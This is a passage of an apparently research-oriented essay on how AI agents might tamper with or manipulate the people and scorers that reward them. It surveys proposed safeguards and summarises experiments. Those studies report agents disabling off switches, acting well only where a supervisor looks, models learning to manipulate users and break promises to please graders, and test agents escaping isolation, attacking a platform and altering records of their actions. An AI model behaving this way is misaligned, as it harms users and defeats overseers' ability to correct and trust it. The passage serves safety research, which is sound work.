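1. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if the AI's code would never have run had that agent followed some other policy.
2. The AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. In such a hypothesis, the AI is probably living in a simulation whose makers want to manipulate it.
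3. In the remaining hypotheses, it decides which precursors are human.
4. It acts on a combination of their utility functions.

An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor. This excludes people the AI has altered or created, so the unaltered human is the one who existed before the AI. Kosoy concludes that the AI gains nothing by modifying people. The exclusion removes the incentive to seek altered people's approval, but the AI could still alter people if the original ones would have liked the results.

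An AI has many precursors, including its engineers' grandparents. Kosoy proposes identifying the user as the nearest precursor, the one whose observations respond soonest and most closely to what the AI does, since a user sees every symbol it prints. But a literal reading of the definition may exclude Ann. If a company was already running the assistant before she signed up, she could not have stopped its code from running, so she would not be a precursor, although the company's engineers would be.

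PreDCA has several other known difficulties:

- If a hypothesis makes it certain that someone builds the AI, supposing that they didn't contradicts the hypothesis, so the definition misses the very person it should find. Kosoy suggests using vaguer versions of the hypothesis.
- The bridge transform may detect the wrong thing. A critic describes one program that tries to prove a mathematical system consistent and another that tries to prove it inconsistent. The result of either one carries information about the other, so the theory can treat both as running when only one is.
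- The theory lets the AI place only positive value on computations. It therefore can't prefer that a computation, such as a mind in agony, not run. Kosoy calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection, and says that every known solution requires accepting something philosophically strange.
- Kosoy at first had no concrete plan for telling humans from other precursors. Kosoy later judged detailed models of human psychology unnecessary, because an AI and a user who interact closely and start from similar assumptions should come to compatible beliefs about who the user is. Kosoy offered this as a conjecture.

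The critic also worried that the makers of a simulation could pose as the user. Kosoy replied that a convincing simulation has to reproduce the whole exchange between the AI and its real user, so it can't make the real user look more distant. Kosoy does accept another drawback. An AI that is confident it has found its user will defer to that user only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires.

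*Finding Goals in the World Model* adapts the idea to an AI that learns a neural network model of the world. One program looks for the human operator in this model and estimates how they behave, and another infers what they want. It scores each candidate utility function U by

2^(−length of U in bits) ÷ (the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the operator, judged by U).

The score is high when U is simple and the operator is good at achieving it. Suppose "Ann wants a dry house" takes 20 bits to write down, and one random policy in 2¹⁶ would keep the house as dry as she does. Its score is 2⁻²⁰ × 2¹⁶ = 1/16. A more complicated function, under which even her plumbing mistakes were deliberate, might take 30 bits, and one random policy in 2²⁰ might achieve it as well as she does. Its score would be 2⁻³⁰ × 2²⁰ = 1/1,024. The first function is 64 times as likely, so the method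 treats her plumbing mistakes as unintended.

But the formula assumes that the operator has already been identified. *Finding Goals in the World Model* says the method works "as long as we have correctly specified the human operator", and warns that a search for agents may also turn up chess programs, thermometers and evolution, with simpler goals and higher intelligence scores. The team tried the formula only on a toy example with very few candidate policies and goals. Nobody on the team knew, even in principle, how to list the computations in a neural network. Two members later called finding and replacing agents in a world model the key difficulty.

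A reader also pointed out that the model that best predicts a person may not be the one she would choose to represent her. Ann's late-night shopping and her New Year's resolutions both help predict her behaviour, but she may want the assistant to act only on the resolutions.

### Where each design gets its human

The table lists what stands for the person in each design, and what happens if it turns out to be something else.

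| Design | Where the human variable comes from | A record | An impostor | An altered person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present reward function | a stored function fitted to past ratings | the agent forges future entries | it serves whoever gave the ratings | it keeps using the altered standards |
| Utility from a world model | a specification matched to the learned model | it edits the record | it pleases the impostor | it counts induced delight as success |
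| Values at a fixed date | a list of names matched to modelled people | it aims for futures that would produce good entries | it uses the impostor's values | it keeps the altered values until the date moves |
| Preferences as a hidden fact | the designers' likelihood for the feedback | it treats high entries as the goal, so forgery pays | it learns the impostor's preferences | it mistakes induced praise for her taste |
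| Decoupled approval | whoever answers the queries | it learns any action that forged entries favour | it learns what the impostor approves of | it learns to repeat M |
| PreDCA | an agent without which the AI would not exist | it finds no user, since a record is not an agent | it serves the impostor, perhaps a simulator | it ignores changes the AI made but not earlier ones |

Decoupled approval comes closest to working without identifying the person, because the agent doesn't plan around what its ratings refer to. An agent that plans over future outcomes can't rely on the channel alone, because it needs some way to tell whether Ann would also like a future that contains high ratings.

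Experiments could settle how serious this is. Researchers could train agents on ratings where the record and the rater's judgement always agree, then give the agents a way to make the two differ and see which one they follow. The researchers should also have each agent predict what the record will show after tampering, because an agent that leaves the record alone only because it can't foresee the higher rating is no evidence for either side. If agents that predict the higher rating correctly still do good work, and keep doing so as their horizons and abilities grow, then a physical channel is probably enough. If tampering rises with the accuracy of their predictions, designers will need another way to tie the agent's objective to the person.

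*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues that agents with different kinds of goal can usually act identically, so behaviour alone may not show which kind an agent has. Researchers would also have to find the parts of the agent's network that represent the record and the judgement, change one at a time, and see which change alters the agent's choice. The formal proposals need a more basic test, such as training a network to model a small world containing one known agent and a thermostat, then checking whether the proposed method picks out the agent.

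## Which changes to a person count as tampering

Even an assistant that knows exactly who Ann is will change her. It answers her questions, shows her wallpapers she hadn't considered, and finishes rooms that she then lives in, and any of these may alter what she likes. If its designers banned all influence, it could hardly do anything for her, so they have to decide which changes count as tampering. They can state their decision using the intended-RF conditions that define tampering on a gridworld, but those conditions don't determine which changes should count.

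### Changing someone without gaining by it

The causal tests show whether an agent could gain by changing a person, not whether it will change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) simulates a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It assumes that users become slightly more interested in whatever topics they see. Even a recommender that has no goal and picks articles at random shifts their preferences. Accurate recommendations shift preferences faster because users keep seeing the same topics.

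Something similar may be happening outside simulations. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that language models measurably shift human language towards their own patterns. A model needs no incentive to do this, since people may pick up the style of what they read.

Researchers disagree about whether to count such effects as incentivized. Everitt and colleagues leave them out, since their test counts only changes that affect the agent's reward. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened had the AI done nothing, and they say an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy influences the person. In their example, an objective rewards an agent only for acting randomly. If acting randomly happens to shift people's views, they count this as incentivized influence, while others would call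 it an accident. The narrower definition is better for predicting what a more capable agent will seek out, though the wider one is closer to what Ann would want to know.

Removing an incentive protects people only if the agent's accidental effects on them are mild. Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if accidental effects on it are mild. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots, but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. This reasoning applies less to Ann if she talks mostly to one assistant. A single bad case can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability.

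### Crediting only some of an action's effects

Farquhar and colleagues propose that designers divide the state of the world into two parts. The "delicate" part, Z, contains whatever is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's opinions. The rest, S, is open to ordinary influence. The agent gets credit only for effects that don't depend on its influence on Z. Designers then don't have to rank political opinions, for example, which they may have no right to do.

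To score an action a, the designers choose a default action ā and a policy π for the agent's later steps. The path-specific objective is the expected value of

U(a, π, Z(ā)) − U(ā, π, Z(ā)).

Here U is the total reward, and Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action. In the first term, Z stays on its default course while the rest of the world develops as it would after a. The second term is the same for every a, so the agent only needs to maximize the first. Maximizing only the first term is equivalent to deleting the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from S in the causal influence diagram. No directed path then leads from an action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental goal to control it. Z can still affect both S and the reward.

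Suppose that Z is Ann's standards and that the default action leaves them at V₀. Working well then scores 0.7 and altering her scores 0.2, as under the present reward function. In the house whose budget Ann controls, however, the present reward function raised the score for altering her to 0.8 because of the altered Ann's savings. The path-specific objective scores the same action as if her standards, and therefore her spending, had stayed the same. Without the extra money, altering her scores only 0.2, so this design removes an incentive that scoring by the present reward function leaves in place.

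The drawback is that the assistant plans for a world that may never exist. If good work will make Ann keener on the house and willing to spend more, the assistant ignores this and may order too little timber. It also gets no credit for the truthful explanation that would raise her rating from 0.7 to 0.8, because the explanation raises the rating by changing her standards.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate and the designers hold it at its current value, the short path stays blocked in the agent's calculation even after a push, so the agent takes the long path. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows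 how to write a penalty for the unwanted behavior, although in this simple example the designers could penalize pushing.

The experimenters also made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. After an accidental push, it took the short path, because the calculation now started with the person in the river. Farquhar and colleagues say this flexibility is often desirable. It would be less desirable in Ann's case, because if the assistant made her dependent by accident and then took her new state as the baseline, any work at all would score 1.0.

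Users' preferences counted as delicate in the recommender simulation. Path-specific training slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but users still grew more interested in what they saw.

### What the designers must know first

The designers have to decide which variables are delicate. In the recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues left users' loyalty out of the delicate state because they assumed that a system may build loyalty by giving good service. The same choice would be a mistake for Ann, because M makes her dependent on the assistant, and dependence looks a lot like loyalty. If the designers protect her taste in houses but not her attachment to the assistant, M can be worth 1.0 again.

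Beliefs are also difficult to classify. If Ann's beliefs are delicate, the assistant gains nothing by telling her a pipe is leaking. If they aren't delicate, the assistant may gain by inventing a leak so that she releases more money. Her beliefs are hard to separate from her preferences, too. For instance, she may stop wanting a carpet once she learns it will make her asthma worse.

The designers also need a causal model, and experiments alone can't supply one for effects that unfold over more than one step. Suppose the assistant redecorates the house, and living there changes Ann's taste. To score the work, the designers need to know how Ann would judge the new decor if she had been living with the old decor all along. No experiment can show this, because she can't live with only the old decor and also live with the new one over the same period. A simulator could compute the answer, but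 only if it modelled Ann accurately, and the designers can only partly observe her state of mind.

Designers must still choose a baseline for Z, for which Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state normally develops, or holding the state at its present value. If Ann is coming to prefer plain rooms on her own, holding her taste fixed will miss the change. A forecast could include it, but if the forecast is wrong, the assistant would serve a taste she never acquires. The baseline must not depend on what the agent actually does, or the incentive to tamper returns.

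Several earlier designs amount to different choices of baseline. Farquhar and colleagues point out that scoring by the present reward function holds that function fixed, while scoring by the reward function a safe policy would have produced uses a default policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default but draws a separate action from it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that all these designs therefore need the delicate state to be stable, an assumption earlier work had not acknowledged.

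### One set of numbers, two people

Carroll and colleagues ask whether any general formula can separate good influence from bad. They use a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which consists of:

- a set of world states s and a set of actions a;
- a set Θ of the person's possible states of mind θ, which include beliefs and moods as well as values;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next state of mind;
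- a reward function R_θ for each state of mind, which scores what happens as the person would judge it in that state.

The model does not specify which θ, or state of mind, should be used to score each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to all of a person's possible states of mind.

One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. At each step, her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge makes her energized by the next step, and leaving her alone makes her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, starting with Diana tired, the totals are:

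| Whose values score the steps | Always nudge | Never nudge | The trainer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana as she is at the start | −300 | 30 | leaves her alone |
| Diana as she is at each step | 100 | 30 | nudges |
| Diana as she is at the end | 300 | 30 | nudges |
| Diana as she would be without the AI | −300 | 30 | leaves her alone |
| energized Diana, whatever happens | 300 | −300 | nudges |

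The last row is an example of what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, where the designers pick the state of mind they consider correct. Under their other three objectives, the trainer also leaves tired Diana alone. One counts only the next reward. Another forbids any change to how her state of mind would have developed on its own. The third allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction by each of her possible values, which rules out nudging because tired Diana objects to every nudge.

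Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana. But the numbers are the same for Bob, who scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes them and at 100 afterwards. If a formula uses only these numbers and leads the trainer to nudge Diana, it will also lead the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right behaviour.

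If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his initial score should arguably be lower. At −1,000, exposure would no longer be the better choice over three steps when each step is scored by the values he holds at the time. But Carroll and colleagues note that the later Bob could raise his own score in response, and so on without end. It isn't clear that scores from different states of mind are comparable.

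A better reply is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while exercise probably makes Diana healthier. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from real people. Their example is therefore strong evidence against relying on a person's scores alone, but it doesn't show that no principle could separate Bob from Diana.

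Carroll and colleagues find that each of their eight objectives either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers can let an AI act only when all of a person's possible selves would agree, but then it may do nothing. Otherwise, they have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and they may get this wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

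### For and against freezing a person at a date

The main argument for freezing someone's preferences is that it protects them when they can't protect themselves. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he won't complain about them, so a safeguard that depends on his complaint comes too late.

People sometimes ask for this protection. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice wants to be healthier, so she tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly. An assistant that kept to her original request would have no reason to do this.

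But Alice may later ask for fast food because she has thought about it and decided she was too strict. The request is the same in both cases, so an assistant frozen at the earlier date would refuse both times. Freezing can also lock in a mistake, as it does when Bob starts out as a believer. Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example, a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy patterns of thought its user endorsed at the start, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

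Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that it is normal for preferences to change. They review psychological research showing that preferences change with age, hunger and circumstances, and that people often value an option more after choosing it. The way people are asked about their preferences can also shape their answers. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. So if the designers record Ann's preferences on a certain date, the record will partly reflect how they worded their questions.

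The right choice probably depends on how long the assistant will serve Ann. Suppose she has a 5% chance each year of outgrowing her present taste for her own reasons. A frozen record of that taste would have a 95% chance of still being right after one year, but less than a 50% chance after 14 years (0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49). Freezing the record does almost no harm for a month's renovation. For a lifelong companion, the designers face Hibbard's question of when to redefine the values it serves, and each redefinition would include any changes the companion has caused in her since the last one.

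### Limits on how much, and on how

Instead of freezing Ann, designers could limit how far the assistant may move her. Kanwal and Tran sketch such a limit. At each time t, they measure the distance Δ(t) between the average state of mind expected with the AI and the average expected under a baseline policy. They then require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B.

The baseline need not be the absence of AI. For a tutoring program, it could be a human tutor.

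This permits some honest persuasion, but it counts a change's duration as well as its size. Let δ be 0.2 and B be 1, with Δ measured once a day. Suppose a truthful explanation permanently raises Ann's rating of good work by 0.1. It adds 0.1 to the total every day and exceeds B on day 11. A trick that raises her rating by 0.15 for the three days in which she signs a contract adds only 0.45, so it passes. Kanwal and Tran also intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so it forbids even slow changes once they become large.

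They add other constraints. One is that the AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Another is that the person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. But an altered Ann would be delighted, so this second constraint doesn't rule out M. A person's approval at the time is not reliable either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which scores replies to train an assistant, and found that it sometimes favoured potentially disempowering replies over available alternatives. The model had no strong preference for such replies, but the paper warns that ratings may capture momentary satisfaction and miss longer-term effects.

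Other researchers look at how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. This matches common sense about Ann, as the table shows for three things her assistant might do:

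| Test | Truthfully explains a difficulty | Makes her dependent | Invents a leak to get more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for effects through her standards | gains nothing | gains nothing | still pays, because it works through her beliefs |
| Limit on change in her preferences | passes if small and brief | fails if large | passes |
| No increase in factual error | passes | may pass | fails |
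| Her approval afterwards | passes | passes | passes unless she finds out |
| No deliberate subversion of honesty or autonomy | passes | fails if deliberate | fails |

The last test gives the most sensible results but is the hardest to apply. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot failed to book a trip because its booking tool returned an error. Training on user feedback taught it to steer some users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A travel agent could honestly ask the same question. The chatbot's question was manipulative because it had learned to ask it to avoid admitting the error, which the user couldn't see.

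Because of the word "deliberately", a recommender that changes people's politics as a side effect doesn't manipulate them under this definition, however large the change. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks can't reliably tell beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

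### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about measurable facts. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. The study compared people with and without a system, as definitions based on inaction require.

A similar trial could randomly give people an assistant trained to win high ratings, an assistant trained with a path-specific objective, or no assistant. If both assistants changed people by similar amounts, removing the incentive to change people would not be enough, and designers would have to limit side effects directly. After some months, the researchers could take the assistants away, wait, tell people how they had changed and why, and ask whether they wanted to keep the changes. Freezing would gain support if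 most people disowned the changes, but if most kept them, a frozen assistant would have been serving people as they used to be.

The trial would still miss anyone like Bob, who might endorse his new beliefs even after learning where they came from. Researchers could also ask people beforehand which kinds of change they would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can score a change from one state of mind to another. Diana might then agree in advance to nudges she will resent, while Bob would rule out being led to believe conspiracy theories.

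*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) provides some evidence of what people would say. It found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or wanted AI to be impartial. But Ann could also change her mind about which influences are acceptable. An assistant that follows the answers she gave in advance lets her tastes change, but still holds her to her earlier rules about what may change them.

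## Whether trained systems behave as the proofs assume

The proofs describe an agent that maximizes the objective its designers wrote down, whichever changes to the human they decide to forbid. Developers can't simply install such an objective in a neural network. They train the network so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and the trained network may pursue something else that happened to earn high rewards during training.

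The designs depend to different degrees on trained systems behaving as the proofs assume. The proof for decoupled approval is about the training update. If its assumption about corrupted ratings holds, training makes altering Ann (M) less likely on average, whatever the network's objective. The claims about scoring by the present reward function are about how an agent plans, so they apply to a trained network only if it plans that way.

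### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a person who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. While the AI does this, its network is probably processing trash and cans, so the reward strengthens those computations. The AI may later learn that the button causes the updates, but it has not been rewarded for thinking about the button. If it cares about trash, it also has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

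Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't organize their lives around that. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that it explores everything. People don't explore that thoroughly, since few try every drug to find out how rewarding it is.

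Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He expected training to favour, over time, an agent that understands the world and picks whatever it thinks will lead to reward, because it would outscore one that tries to complete the task. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that an agent might come to care about the task early on and then avoid experiences that would change this. Christiano thought this would work only if reward and task completion always matched in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

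Ann's ratings don't meet that condition. Suppose good work always gets 0.7, but on 5% of jobs she would give 0.9 to something showy and badly made. An assistant that aims at her ratings averages 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.71, and one that aims at good work averages 0.70, so training favours the first by 0.01 per job. Byrnes points out that other features of training, such as a built-in bias towards simpler networks, can outweigh such a small difference. The difference becomes much larger if the assistant ever tries M, which earns 1.0.

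The incentives in the proofs therefore still help predict which behavior training will reinforce once an agent has tried it. Turner accepts a version of this. He thinks it is useful to ask what training selects for, mainly to find possible failures that researchers can then check against how the training works.

### Agents that plan with learned desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers an agent that plans ahead. It learns a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how much reward each plan will bring, and it picks the plan with the highest estimate. A separate process compares the estimates with the actual rewards and corrects the value function.

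The agent therefore pursues whatever its value function currently favours, which Byrnes calls its desires. These may include a desire for reward itself. He distinguishes a weak drive for reward, where the agent prefers more reward if other things are equal, from a strong drive, where it cares about nothing else. If either becomes a problem, he expects it to be the weak drive.

One of his reasons is that the correcting process changes nothing when the estimates are right. Suppose Ann's assistant has learned to expect a reward of 0.7 for good work, and gets it. If it later discovers that a number on a form also predicts its reward, there is no error to correct, so it doesn't learn to pursue the number. But if it alters Ann by accident, expecting 0.2 and receiving 1.0, the error is 0.8. The correction then makes the assistant favour whatever it was representing at the time, which could be Ann's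 delight, her dependence or the number on the form. So an assistant may be safe only until it finds M by accident.

Unlike the agent in the proofs about the current reward function, this agent can't use the reward function to evaluate imagined futures. It learns about the function only from the rewards it receives, so it plans with an approximation. He expects it to try by default to stop anyone from editing its desires, as the considering agent does on the board of rocks and diamonds.

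The writer Gwern argued that a broad range of algorithms treat reward as their target. In the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a reader asked for proofs or experiments that would show which ones do. A theorem about a related question shows that the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal.

### Which algorithms ignore an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what agents learn when a supervisor, or damage to the agent, sometimes replaces the action they chose. They compared four algorithms:

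- Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if a supervisor is going to override it.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the next action will come from the agent's own policy, again without any override.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually took place. It takes future overrides into account, but not an override of the action it is choosing now.
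- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they take every override into account.

Langlois and Everitt prove that if Q-learning and virtual Sarsa keep trying every action in every state, they end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode them. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it learns about the policy it is following, which contradicts an earlier explanation that algorithms that learn this way adapt to overrides.

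They tested the algorithms on a task that the agent can do in a simulation or in reality. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 or 3. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. The agent ends up in the place it didn't choose 10% of the time. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result:

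| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |
| (honest policy, which none learned) | reality | works honestly | works honestly | 1.8 |

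Evolution strategies found the policy with the most reward, but that policy behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the agents that earned the least reward, because those agents' failures make the flaw obvious.

Algorithms that ignore overrides can also fail to protect themselves. In another small world, the agent can drink whisky that makes its later moves erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two algorithms avoided it. But when the agent could disable its own off switch, the two that avoided the whisky disabled it, and the two that drank the whisky left the switch alone. The time-inconsistency-ignoring agent likewise accepts correction but doesn't protect itself from damage.

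None of this would protect Ann, because altering her changes the state of the world, and Q-learning does learn which states its actions lead to. Langlois and Everitt similarly point out that if the algorithm records the move the agent intended instead of the one it made, Q-learning treats the stumbling caused by the whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt did not test the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models.

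### A test of the present-reward-function design

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a method for deep learning. They treat each new experience as a possible modification of the agent:

1. The agent first trains on data without any tampering. From these it learns a reward model and an estimate of long-term value.
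2. When a later reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores both copies' behaviour with its present reward model and value estimate.
4. It learns from the experience only if the copy that included it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose Ann's assistant alters her by chance and receives a reward of 1.0, having predicted 0.2. It then compares two copies of itself, one that learns from this experience and one that doesn't. The copy that learns from it chooses M, which the present reward model scores at 0.2. The other copy works well and scores 0.7, so the assistant discards the experience.

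Opryshko and his co-authors tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward. Agents trained with the method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a version of rocks and diamonds where a switch made the reward for rocks 10, they still favoured diamonds.

A simpler method was almost as good. The experimenters froze the reward model after its initial training on clean data and let the agent learn from every experience. This agent did as well as the one with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a gridworld where a shortcut reduces the agent's reward only if a supervisor is present. In one run with a four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model. Its predicted reward rose far above anything it could achieve, while its true performance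 collapsed.

Another gridworld is relevant to Hibbard's model-based utility. The agent has to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tomato look watered. An agent using the method avoided the bucket only when the experimenters gave it a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. This supports judging outcomes by a model instead of by appearances, but it doesn't test the harder part of Hibbard's proposal, where the agent has to learn the model and find the tomatoes in it.

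Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true values, the agent rejects any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. They can't guarantee that ε is small, and they warn that mistakes in the initial values can become entrenched. Without clean data at the start, the method did no better than an ordinary learner. Even a purely visual change, from one supervisor on the board to ten, made the method less reliable.

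The agent can also miss slow changes. To save computing, it skips the check when a reward is close to its prediction, within 0.05 in the gridworlds. If Ann's rating of M rose by 0.04 at a time and the reward model caught up after each step, her rating could go from 0.2 to 1.0 in 20 steps without any check. Checking every experience takes more computing, but it should catch the change when M is about to be rated above good work.

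### Language models that influence the rater

Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated users' ratings. The models had already been through safety training, but they still became manipulative within a few rounds. So did a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

When trained models wrote out their reasoning before answering users in therapy-style conversations, they almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens a way of behaving without becoming the goal. But Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers. Encouraging a user to take drugs is also just as harmful whether or not the model is seeking a thumbs-up.

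Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce manipulation, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the travel assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem in the manipulative models.

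Williams and colleagues say that testing real users would have been costly and perhaps unethical. They instead cite a study of human evaluators by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. The study is evidence that models can change real people's beliefs about an answer, but not that they can change what people value.

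### Language models that aim at the scorer

There is more evidence about automated scoring. In 2024, Denison and colleagues' models progressed from flattery to editing their own reward functions, though only rarely. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training, the kind a company uses for its real products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among the evidence that models trained on overt reward hacking also misbehave more in unfamiliar situations. Telling a model during training that the exploit is acceptable reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

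These results don't show whether a model pursues the task or the grader's approval, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The team didn't put this information in the prompt, because a model might then recognize that it was being tested.

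Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
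| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend was similar across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority supposedly preferred different code styles. When the documents described two authorities with conflicting preferences, neither of them the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that an open model trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

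This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow what it believes the grader wants, even against its developers' wishes. It favours Christiano's prediction over Turner's. But it doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. A model might seek approval to avoid retraining, and Højmark's team doesn't try to separate this from seeking approval for its own sake. The promise-breaking models also completed a task, whereas Turner's definition requires an agent to prefer reward without the task to the task without reward.

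An incident in July 2026 showed how far agents may go to satisfy a scorer. OpenAI was testing agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing answers mattered less, because they could already produce answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

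At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined were interested in altering the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about misleading the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents' behaviour doesn't quite fit the idea that each was maximizing its own score. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although the agents that recruited them often looked for ones with little left to lose. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't show that reward caused it. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the data, and these were often unreliable.

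These agents tried to fool a scoring program, and nothing suggests that they tried to change what any person valued. That does not show that models are unlikely to change people. An agent can study and test a scorer within hours, while a person's values usually change over many conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour much. Better training methods for long conversations could remove that obstacle.

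### Tests with real people, and a deciding experiment

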